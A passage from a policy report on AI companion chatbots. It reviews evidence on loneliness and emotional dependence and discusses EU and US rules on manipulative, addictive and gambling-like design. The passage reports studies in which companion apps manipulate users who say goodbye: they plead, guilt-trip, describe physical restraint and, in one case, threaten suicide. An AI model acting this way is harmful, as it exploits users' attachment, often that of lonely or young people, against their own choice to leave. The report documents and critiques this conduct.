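The third user is a 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot for twenty minutes each night. Her use is light and may do no more harm than a diary. The worry is that she has stopped telling anyone else. A companion could displace friendships and quarrels she has not yet had, through which she would learn to handle disagreement. JCOTS lists this loss of social learning among the possible harms of chatbots. The loss is hard to measure because she has no earlier level of adult functioning to compare with. It would be useful to ask whether she can skip a night without distress, sleeps enough, and would take a serious problem to a person.

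Researchers have begun to survey adolescents. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* surveyed 1,622 of them using a five-item measure adapted from questions about people and robots. But the largest experiments have enrolled adults.

### Relief from loneliness

There is reasonable evidence that talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues proposed in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that feeling heard would matter more than how well the chatbot handled the conversation. Suh and colleagues summarise the result as a temporary reduction in loneliness, particularly among users who felt heard.

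Lonely people may have the most to gain from AI companions, but the evidence conflicts. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was most strongly linked to higher well-being among the loneliest. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Both findings are associations, and it would be unwise to base a rule for isolated adults, such as the man with multiple sclerosis, on either.

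It is less clear whether the relief lasts. JCOTS cites a study of AI trained to treat mental health conditions in which depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

A chatbot's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomized study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling.

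Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that students also needed the chance to support someone else. The students paired with a person were the most likely to continue chatting after the study, so the chatbot was not especially hard to give up. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, cautions that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that more isolated users, such as elderly adults, might benefit more from a chatbot.

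### What randomized trials have found

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day. After the first week, their mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

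After Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, participants who spent longer with the chatbot were more dependent on it (a regression coefficient, β, of 0.10) and lonelier (0.03) at the end, and they socialized less with other people (−0.05). But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may have talked to ChatGPT more. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out the effects of holidays or the season.

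At a given amount of use, people randomly assigned to the engaging voice were, surprisingly, less dependent than those assigned to text (β = −0.11). Assigned personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, but slightly more loneliness. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which the type of chatbot itself affected, so they are less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomized groups. Still, they give little support to the assumption that a more human-sounding product must create more dependence.

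In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized the chatbot's warmth more precisely. They adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers tested whether "liking" the AI and "wanting" it would change differently, since dependence can develop when people want something more while enjoying it less.

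| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
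| Loneliness and social connection after four weeks | No clear difference |

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency formation because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces one more case for every 23 people than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about four percentage points. Most people with this pattern would therefore probably have shown it with the relationship-avoiding chatbot too. The effect was larger when relationship-seeking AI was combined with emotional conversations, at one additional case for every 11 people. The classification did not test whether anyone struggled to stop or gave up other relationships, so it is at most an early sign of dependence.

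Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions of the model, and the warmest versions put people off, so a rule against only the most extreme displays of affection would miss the versions that produced the most attachment. Giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, which weakens the case for regulating memory, although a month may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

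Researchers can also measure a product's effect by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16). People who took the longer break also met more people in person. Participants knew how long their break was, which may have affected their answers, but this is some of the best evidence so far that chatbots can displace human contact.

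Most of these participants were not using ChatGPT as a companion, as 84% said they used it most often for productivity. During the break, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the AI. An assistant can evidently reduce contact with other people even when its users are not emotionally dependent on it, and a law aimed at emotional dependence would not address that reduction.

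### Following people for a year

None of these trials lasted long enough to detect harm that builds up over many months. Studies that follow users for a year can detect it, but they do not assign users at random.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to companions is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that companions make them lonelier. Both may be true, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses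 as exploratory.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people in person. The indirect associations were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being were all measured in the second survey, so the results would fit equally well if people became depressed, withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

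In a smaller study of people's reasons for using AI, Suh and colleagues contacted 114 participants from the 2024 experiment a year later. Stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, predicted more problematic use. This link was explained mainly by using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, and much less by how often people used it. If larger studies confirm this, counting hours would be a poor way to find users at risk. Loneliness at the start did not reliably predict problematic use, though a study of 114 people could easily miss a modest effect.

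### What people report on Reddit

Reddit posts contain details that surveys rarely capture, but they come only from people who chose to post. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions and grouped the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. They then matched the harms people described to Griffiths' six components.

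Romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Life disruption, which includes damage to offline relationships and personal goals, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If that pattern holds more widely, a law that singles out romantic companions would miss some of the most disruptive relationships. However, the researchers inferred these signs from Reddit posts and diagnosed nobody. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika community, and the researchers took only popular posts from the Character.AI community. The percentages describe what people write about on Reddit and are weak evidence of how common dependence is among users.

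Shen's team searched specifically for accounts of addiction and analysed 334 posts and comments. They identified three types:

- Escapist Roleplay, in which people immerse themselves in fictional scenarios
- Pseudosocial Companion, in which the chatbot stands in for a relationship
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole, in which people keep pursuing questions and information

In all the types, users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Strategies for cutting down seemed to work differently across types, and finding a substitute activity, for example, may be more effective for role-players. Shen and colleagues give good evidence that some people experience their use as addictive, and in more than one way. Because they searched for such people, their study cannot show how many there are. Emotional dependence best describes the Pseudosocial Companion type, so rules built around it could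 overlook people of other types, such as someone who stays up until dawn asking questions.

### The social media dispute and acting before proof

Researchers have had a similar argument about social media and adolescents. The small correlation between heavy use and distress may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Fang and colleagues describe a loop in which lonely people spend longer on social media, compare themselves with others, and become lonelier. If that is right, the product can harm people who were already lonely, and a rule that interrupts the loop could help them.

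As in A/B tests, serious harm to a few people may barely change the average. Suppose a companion lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation, which is a large drop, and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, a trial would need roughly 40,000 people in each of two groups. Kirk and colleagues ran one of the largest trials so far, and their margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. They found no average difference, which is reassuring about the typical adult, but legislators can learn little from it about the worst-affected 2%.

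JCOTS gives another reason to act before there is proof, since companies hold data that researchers need. It recommends that new laws require transparency and that legislators review the laws' effects once they are enacted. The argument for acting early is persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as publishing safety data or changing a default setting. It is less persuasive for a ban that would take a companion away from an isolated adult, because the evidence that some people benefit is about as good as the evidence that others are harmed.

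Legislators could also require better evidence from companies. A law could require a large provider to run a test like Meta's with adult users, for a year instead of seven days. The provider would compare its usual companion with a less engaging version and publish how each version's users scored on loneliness, time with other people and difficulty cutting back.

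## Manipulative and addictive design

Rules on design avoid part of the measurement problem, because a regulator can enforce them by examining the product, without showing that any particular user became dependent. But the regulator still needs a definition of bad design, and legislators wrote most existing definitions with buttons, menus and feeds in mind.

### Persuasion, manipulation and addictive design

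Persuasion offers people a reason or an attraction that they can see and weigh, as when a companion app advertises a new voice. Manipulation deceives people or exploits feelings such as guilt or fear, so that they act against their own judgement. Addictive design encourages compulsive or excessive use but need not deceive anyone. For example, people find it hard to stop scrolling through an infinite feed even though it hides nothing from them.

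European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, separates the categories similarly. Its *A fair digital future at risk* lists infinite scroll, streaks and variable rewards (unpredictable ones) as addictive design, and pre-ticked boxes and confusing toggles as deceptive design. One product can contain both. A counter showing 40 consecutive days of chatting is addictive. If the app adds that the companion will be heartbroken when the count resets, it is also manipulating the user.

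Definitions of manipulative design differ on whether the designer must intend the manipulation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of companion apps, counts an interface as a dark pattern if it steers choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This definition suits AI companions because a company that selects replies by how often users return can end up with manipulative ones that nobody planned, as in the good-night example. A law that required proof of intent would rarely apply in such cases.

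### How the law defines them

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA defines online platforms as services that publish their users' material to the public, so Article 25 usually does not cover private chats with an AI companion. It also does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

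On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 of the DFA resembles Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) also lists free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions.

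Article 17 of the DFA deals with addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the DFA and the KIDS Act proposals. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions as features that can lead people to use a service compulsively or too much, and it mainly requires companies to let users switch them off. Eastmoney's report on the leaked draft, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), describes the AI systems in question as ones that prolong interaction by simulating relationships, which is close to a definition of an AI companion.

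Article 3(3) would make a less conspicuous change that may matter as much. EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Someone who stays another hour in a free app buys nothing, so the company could argue that they made no such decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the article would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A companion that talked a non-paying user out of leaving would then be influencing a decision that the law protects.

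The DFA would also change who counts as vulnerable. Besides age and disability, Article 5(3) refers to a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and her co-authors welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, objects that ordinary loneliness or exhaustion can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. The test might cover a recently divorced user but not one who has been lonely for years.

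American feed laws have a much narrower target. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. Both define the term as a feed that uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to select or rank media generated or shared by users. Both also restrict notifications at night. In 2026 California added a law on addictive features for under-16s.

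The two feed laws would not cover a companion's conversation, because a model writes the replies. But three of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined also have marketplaces where users share characters they have made. A marketplace like this could count as an addictive feed if the app ranked the characters using information about a teenager.

| Rule | Status | Main restriction | Would it cover a companion's replies? |
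|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Usually not |
| DFA, Article 10 and annex | Proposed | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces of any trader | Probably, if a reply counts as part of the interface |
| DFA, Article 17 | Proposed | Addictive features without an off switch | Yes, for certain AI interactions |
| SAFE for Kids Act and SB 976 | Passed in 2024 | Personalised feeds for minors without parental consent | No |

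### Enforcement against feeds

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The case rests on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, not on Article 25. The Commission considered that TikTok had ignored warning signs, such as how long minors used the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing the recommendation system.

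TikTok called the findings meritless. After a preliminary finding, a company can inspect the file and respond. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the final decision goes against it.

An earlier TikTok case moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The company could drop the rewards without changing its main product, but removing infinite scroll and personalised recommendations would change it. Similarly, the provider of a companion app could easily drop a daily bonus, but changing the companion's personality would change the main product.

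General bans on deception have a poorer record. Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems* cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps among EU consumers, although misleading practices were already illegal. The figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a single trivial trick is enough to count. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law covers the harms the DFA addresses, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about coverage, but regulators had to establish unfairness case by case, which a blacklist would save them from doing. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the case-by-case approach did little to protect people.

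A few experiments have tested the effects of removing or changing engagement features. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) found that, among 76 Netflix users, those who turned autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz et al., 2019) found that people who received their notifications in three daily batches felt less stressed and more in control. People who received no notifications gained little and became more anxious about missing something.

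The closest test of the American feed laws is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Guess and colleagues moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Participants spent much less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Removing a feature can reduce use, but the evidence that it makes people better off is weaker. All three experiments also studied adults, while the feed laws protect minors.

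### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among the users who had sent the most messages, the share was more than half. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and a social media feed gets no such signal when someone silently closes it.

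The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. PolyBuzz produced manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

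Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had published their efforts to raise retention. So a company's interest in retention does not reliably predict how its chatbot responds to a goodbye. The audit could not determine where the manipulative replies came from. Training may have produced some of them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors also chose among popular characters, and their creators may have written some of these characters to be possessive.

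De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and each person could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. One of the mildest, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," was the most effective.

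In a separate experiment, 1,137 US adults read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) | Intention to criticise it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
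| Physical restraint ("grabs you by the arm") | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Claim that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no messages after it. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

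Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. The extra seconds were not a sign of enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had carried on, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock. In a further experiment with 1,160 US adults, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on an established bond.

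Companies have a commercial reason to remove the clingy and threatening replies, because people dislike them, but no such reason to remove the hint, which kept people longest and provoked no more backlash than a neutral farewell. Competition will therefore probably leave the most effective tactic in place. However, these ratings came from people who had read a single exchange, and someone who sees the same trick every night for a month may resent it.

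### When users try to end the relationship

Ending a relationship with an AI companion is more serious than logging off for the night. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell message made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a character that had become insulting and possessive, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left.

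The suicide threat shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Another user created that character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a novel. The platform supplied the model and the product, and could presumably have blocked the threat. But its designers may not have chosen the character's personality.

The chatbots also behaved in less dramatic but more constant ways, ending nearly every reply with a question, asking for reassurance and moving quickly towards romance. One participant reported that arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to make up with him. Chen and Hiniker call such methods relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning ones that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully and match the user's level of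 intimacy instead of always raising it.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because it recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Some participants welcomed behaviour that a regulator might find suspicious. One autistic participant valued a companion that claimed to share his experience of an unsympathetic family, and thought it well worth $40.

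Rauh and colleagues studied the parts of companion apps outside the conversation. In November 2025 they recorded scripted walk-throughs of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and annotated the recordings. They counted 87 dark patterns in how the apps presented information, 100 in how they presented choices, and 89 others. Many were familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" to decline.

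Other features depended on the user's relationship with the companion. Linky, Paradot and Replika divide that relationship into levels, and reaching a higher one can unlock more "intimacy" with the character. Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories of the user, then pitched an upgrade when the researcher tried to read them. Replika places the companion's avatar behind its subscription screen. When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the companions expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply."

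These counts depend on judgement. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the "other" dark patterns, twice their average rate, often because they could not agree on when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. They also looked only for what a new user would see, and companion apps change quickly. But they found dark patterns in every app, so a regulator using an ordinary checklist would find plenty to investigate before reviewing any generated text.

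### Can a list ban a sentence?

In principle, a law can define a manipulative tactic by its meaning rather than by a button or a menu. The EU's existing blacklist already forbids traders to tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy, or to create the impression that consumers cannot leave the premises until they have agreed a contract. These bans resemble rules against a chatbot that says it needs the user to stay or describes grabbing the user's arm. According to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the blacklist's existing bans. These two concern purchases and contracts, though, so legislators would have to adapt them to conversations.

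The new entries fit companions less well. A ban on repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision would fit a chatbot that answered every goodbye with another plea to stay. It might not cover a single plea, which was enough to prolong the chat in the farewell experiments. Lawyers could also dispute whether a generated reply is part of the "online interface". Rauh and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they recorded 171 examples of human-like design. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to the model's output, but could not separate the two in the other 20.

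Whether a phrase is manipulative also depends on context. "Before you go, one more thing" is manipulative if the chatbot has nothing to add, and useful if the user asked for a reminder to take some medicine. If a goodbye suggests that the user is suicidal, the chatbot should try to keep the conversation going. A ban on particular phrases would therefore block some good replies, and a model trained to bring users back would learn new phrases. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive patterns follow predictably from engagement-driven business models, which is a reason to expect new phrases to replace the banned ones.

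No provider can promise that a language model will never write a forbidden sentence, either. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an app handling a million goodbyes a day would produce 15,000 manipulative replies a day and could still pass the same audit. A workable rule would set a maximum rate, or require reasonable steps to keep the rate low, and would specify how to test compliance. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues is a good starting point, because a regulator could repeat it cheaply after each update.

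The EU's AI Act could cover manipulative designs without listing each one. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and Rauh and colleagues ask whether companions' dark patterns qualify. The prohibition applies only where there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A suicide threat aimed at a user who wants to leave might meet that standard, but keeping a user chatting for an extra eighty seconds probably would not.

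### An off switch for a personality

The off switch in Article 17 makes sense for features that a provider can separate from the companion, such as notifications, daily rewards, relationship levels, unprompted messages and perhaps the question at the end of every reply. A user who turned these off would keep the same companion and might find it easier to stop using.

Affection is harder to switch off, because a companion that stopped expressing it would seem like a different character. The people who most need such a switch are also likely to be the most reluctant to use it. Few of the Replika users who mourned the loss of erotic roleplay would have switched it off themselves.

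A dial that lets users set a model's warmth might work better, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that developers can adjust warmth. But moderate warmth produced the most attachment in that trial, so a user who turned the dial down from its highest setting to the middle could become more attached.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves against features that companies design and test to keep them engaged. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that exhaust people and eventually discredit the law. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default, with users free to turn them on.

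The Commission considered switching off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That group is hardly representative, and many people do like autoplay, so the concern about consumers' experience is reasonable. But it is harder to reconcile with the TikTok case, in which the Commission faulted protective tools that users could easily dismiss. For children, the recommendations summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* already include turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default.

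For AI companions, the choice between opt-in and opt-out matters mostly for features other than the companionship itself. Anyone who downloads an app advertised as a girlfriend has in effect opted in to affection, so a default setting for it would change little. Far fewer people download the app for daily bonuses or dozens of notifications, so these could be off by default with little loss to users.

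The ban in Article 10 should cover a companion's pleas to users who are trying to leave, even if users can switch them off. The proposal leaves some doubt about this. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether an addictive feature could still be unlawful as manipulation if the company offers an opt-out, and warns that the opt-out could become a convenient defence. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence stating that compliance with Article 17 does not excuse a breach of Article 10.

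### Reach, compliance, effect and durability

Article 10 would apply to any trader's interface, so it would also cover general-purpose assistants. Six of the 16 participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had formed their relationships with such chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). A ban limited to apps marketed for companionship would not have covered those six relationships.

Companies could comply with the interface rules fairly quickly, and a regulator could check most of them with a phone and a script. The DFA would apply 12 months after it entered into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls a short time to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. Companies would need longer to fix their chatbots' replies than their buttons, but Flourish shows that an app can keep the rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes low, at least if it is a wellness app.

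The effect on harm is the weakest part of the case. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the DFA's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, but that figure covers practices ranging from subscriptions to influencer marketing. De Freitas and colleagues studied only a single goodbye and leave the effect of repeated exposure to future research. Shorter goodbyes would probably do little for most users' well-being. A ban could matter more when someone cancels a subscription or deletes a companion, because a successful plea then may prolong the relationship by months. Regulators should therefore start their tests there.

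How well the rules last depends partly on how quickly they can change. The DFA would let the Commission add patterns to the blacklist without a new law, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over the limits of that power. Article 29 would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the digital fairness rules. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on the proposal, and could weaken or strengthen any of it. In the United States, companies have challenged laws on social media feeds as restrictions on speech, and a ban on particular replies by AI companions would be even more directly open to that challenge.

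## Gambling-like mechanics

Most gambling rules concern payments, odds and the speed of play, so regulators rarely have to judge what a sentence means. Governments began applying such rules to video games because of loot boxes, which players buy or earn without knowing what is inside. The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing* cites S&P research that puts game companies' worldwide income from chance-based mechanics at about $23 billion in 2025. Companies can sell random items through AI companions too, but much of what attaches people to companions involves no bet.

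### When a loot box counts as gambling

Most legal definitions of gambling have three elements: the player stakes something of value, chance at least partly determines the result, and the winner receives a prize of value. A paid loot box has the first two. The third is usually harder to establish, because the prize tends to be an in-game item, such as a costume or a footballer, that the publisher forbids players to sell.

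Under Great Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a prize means money or money's worth, so the Act generally doesn't cover loot boxes unless players can cash out what they win. Belgian law counts a gain of any kind as a prize. Belgium's regulator considers even simulated gambling games that never pay out money to be gambling, according to *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, a peer review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports. Washington State's definition of a "thing of value" includes the extension of a service or entertainment. In 2018 a US appeals court held that virtual casino chips met that definition because players needed them to keep playing.

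Dutch courts disagreed about whether the card packs in Electronic Arts' FIFA football games were a separate game of chance. The Dutch regulator imposed penalties of up to €10 million on the company over the packs in 2019. The country's highest administrative court overturned the penalties in March 2022, reasoning that the packs were part of a larger game of skill. The packs were therefore lawful in the Netherlands, although the Belgian regulator considered them unlawful gambling.

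### Why unpredictable rewards keep people going

A variable reward arrives unpredictably. Suppose two companion apps award hearts for chatting. App A gives a heart after every fifth message, while App B has a 20% chance of giving one after each message. Over 100 messages, both give 20 hearts on average.

Someone who has just earned a heart on App A knows that the next four messages will earn nothing, so this is a natural moment to stop. App B has no such moment, because every message has the same 20% chance of earning a heart.

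The apps would also affect users differently if the developers stopped giving hearts. A user of App A would notice by the fifth message. On App B, ten messages in a row earn nothing 11% of the time even when the system is working normally (0.8¹⁰), so a user could reasonably keep going for much longer. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found the same persistence in animals, which kept responding longer after the food stopped if it had previously arrived unpredictably.

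Psychologists call App B's schedule variable-ratio, because the reward depends on how many times the user acts. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable amount of time. Slot machines and loot boxes use variable-ratio schedules.

### Bans and disclosure rules in practice

Belgium's regulator declared in 2018 that publishers had to remove paid loot boxes. Some large companies obeyed. Electronic Arts stopped selling FIFA's virtual currency there, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. But the legal researcher Leon Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on the Belgian App Store still sold loot boxes for real money (*The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*, 2023). 80 Level's *Study shows Belgium's loot boxes ban proved ineffective* puts the figure at 80% among games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

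Users could also easily get around the measures that complying companies had taken, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds that Belgium's loot box ban isn't being enforced*. Xiao opened loot boxes from British versions of games while in Belgium. He argues that the ban gave parents a false sense of security and let companies that ignored it replace those that had left. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

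Enforcement seems to have stayed weak. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that a member of the Flemish Parliament raised the issue of such advertising in March 2025. A Belgian court referred a case against Apple to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled. Most of the market never complied with the ban, so Belgium's experience provides little evidence on whether an enforced ban would reduce harm.

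Other governments have required or encouraged companies to publish the odds. China made this a legal duty in 2017. The British government left further protection to the industry, whose trade body published principles that took effect in July 2024. Apple also has its own worldwide rule for iPhone games. Researchers have checked the highest-grossing iPhone games against each of these rules.

| Rule | Games with loot boxes that complied |
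|---|---|
| China's legal duty to disclose odds | 95.6% disclosed them, but only 5.5% showed them automatically on the purchase page |
| Apple's odds rule, checked in the UK in 2021 | 64% disclosed them |
| UK industry principles, checked in 2024 | 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and none sought explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy them |

Companies complied much more often with China's law on disclosing loot box odds than with the voluntary rules, but many complied only technically, putting the odds where few buyers would look. Displaying the odds more prominently might not have reduced spending much. In a survey of Chinese players, only about a fifth of the loot box buyers who had seen the odds reported spending less as a result.

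The case for stronger rules depends partly on who pays for loot boxes. Xiao and co-authors cite a study in which the top 1% of spenders accounted for 26.3% of loot box revenue, and a survey in which 22.9% of British 11- to 16-year-olds had paid for loot boxes. Xiao notes in *Breaking Ban* that people who spend more on loot boxes also tend to report more severe gambling problems. This correlation doesn't establish that loot boxes cause gambling problems, since people who already have gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes. Either way, the revenue comes disproportionately from people who may have trouble stopping, which is a reasonable ground for limiting how much they can spend.

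### Regulating loot boxes without calling them gambling

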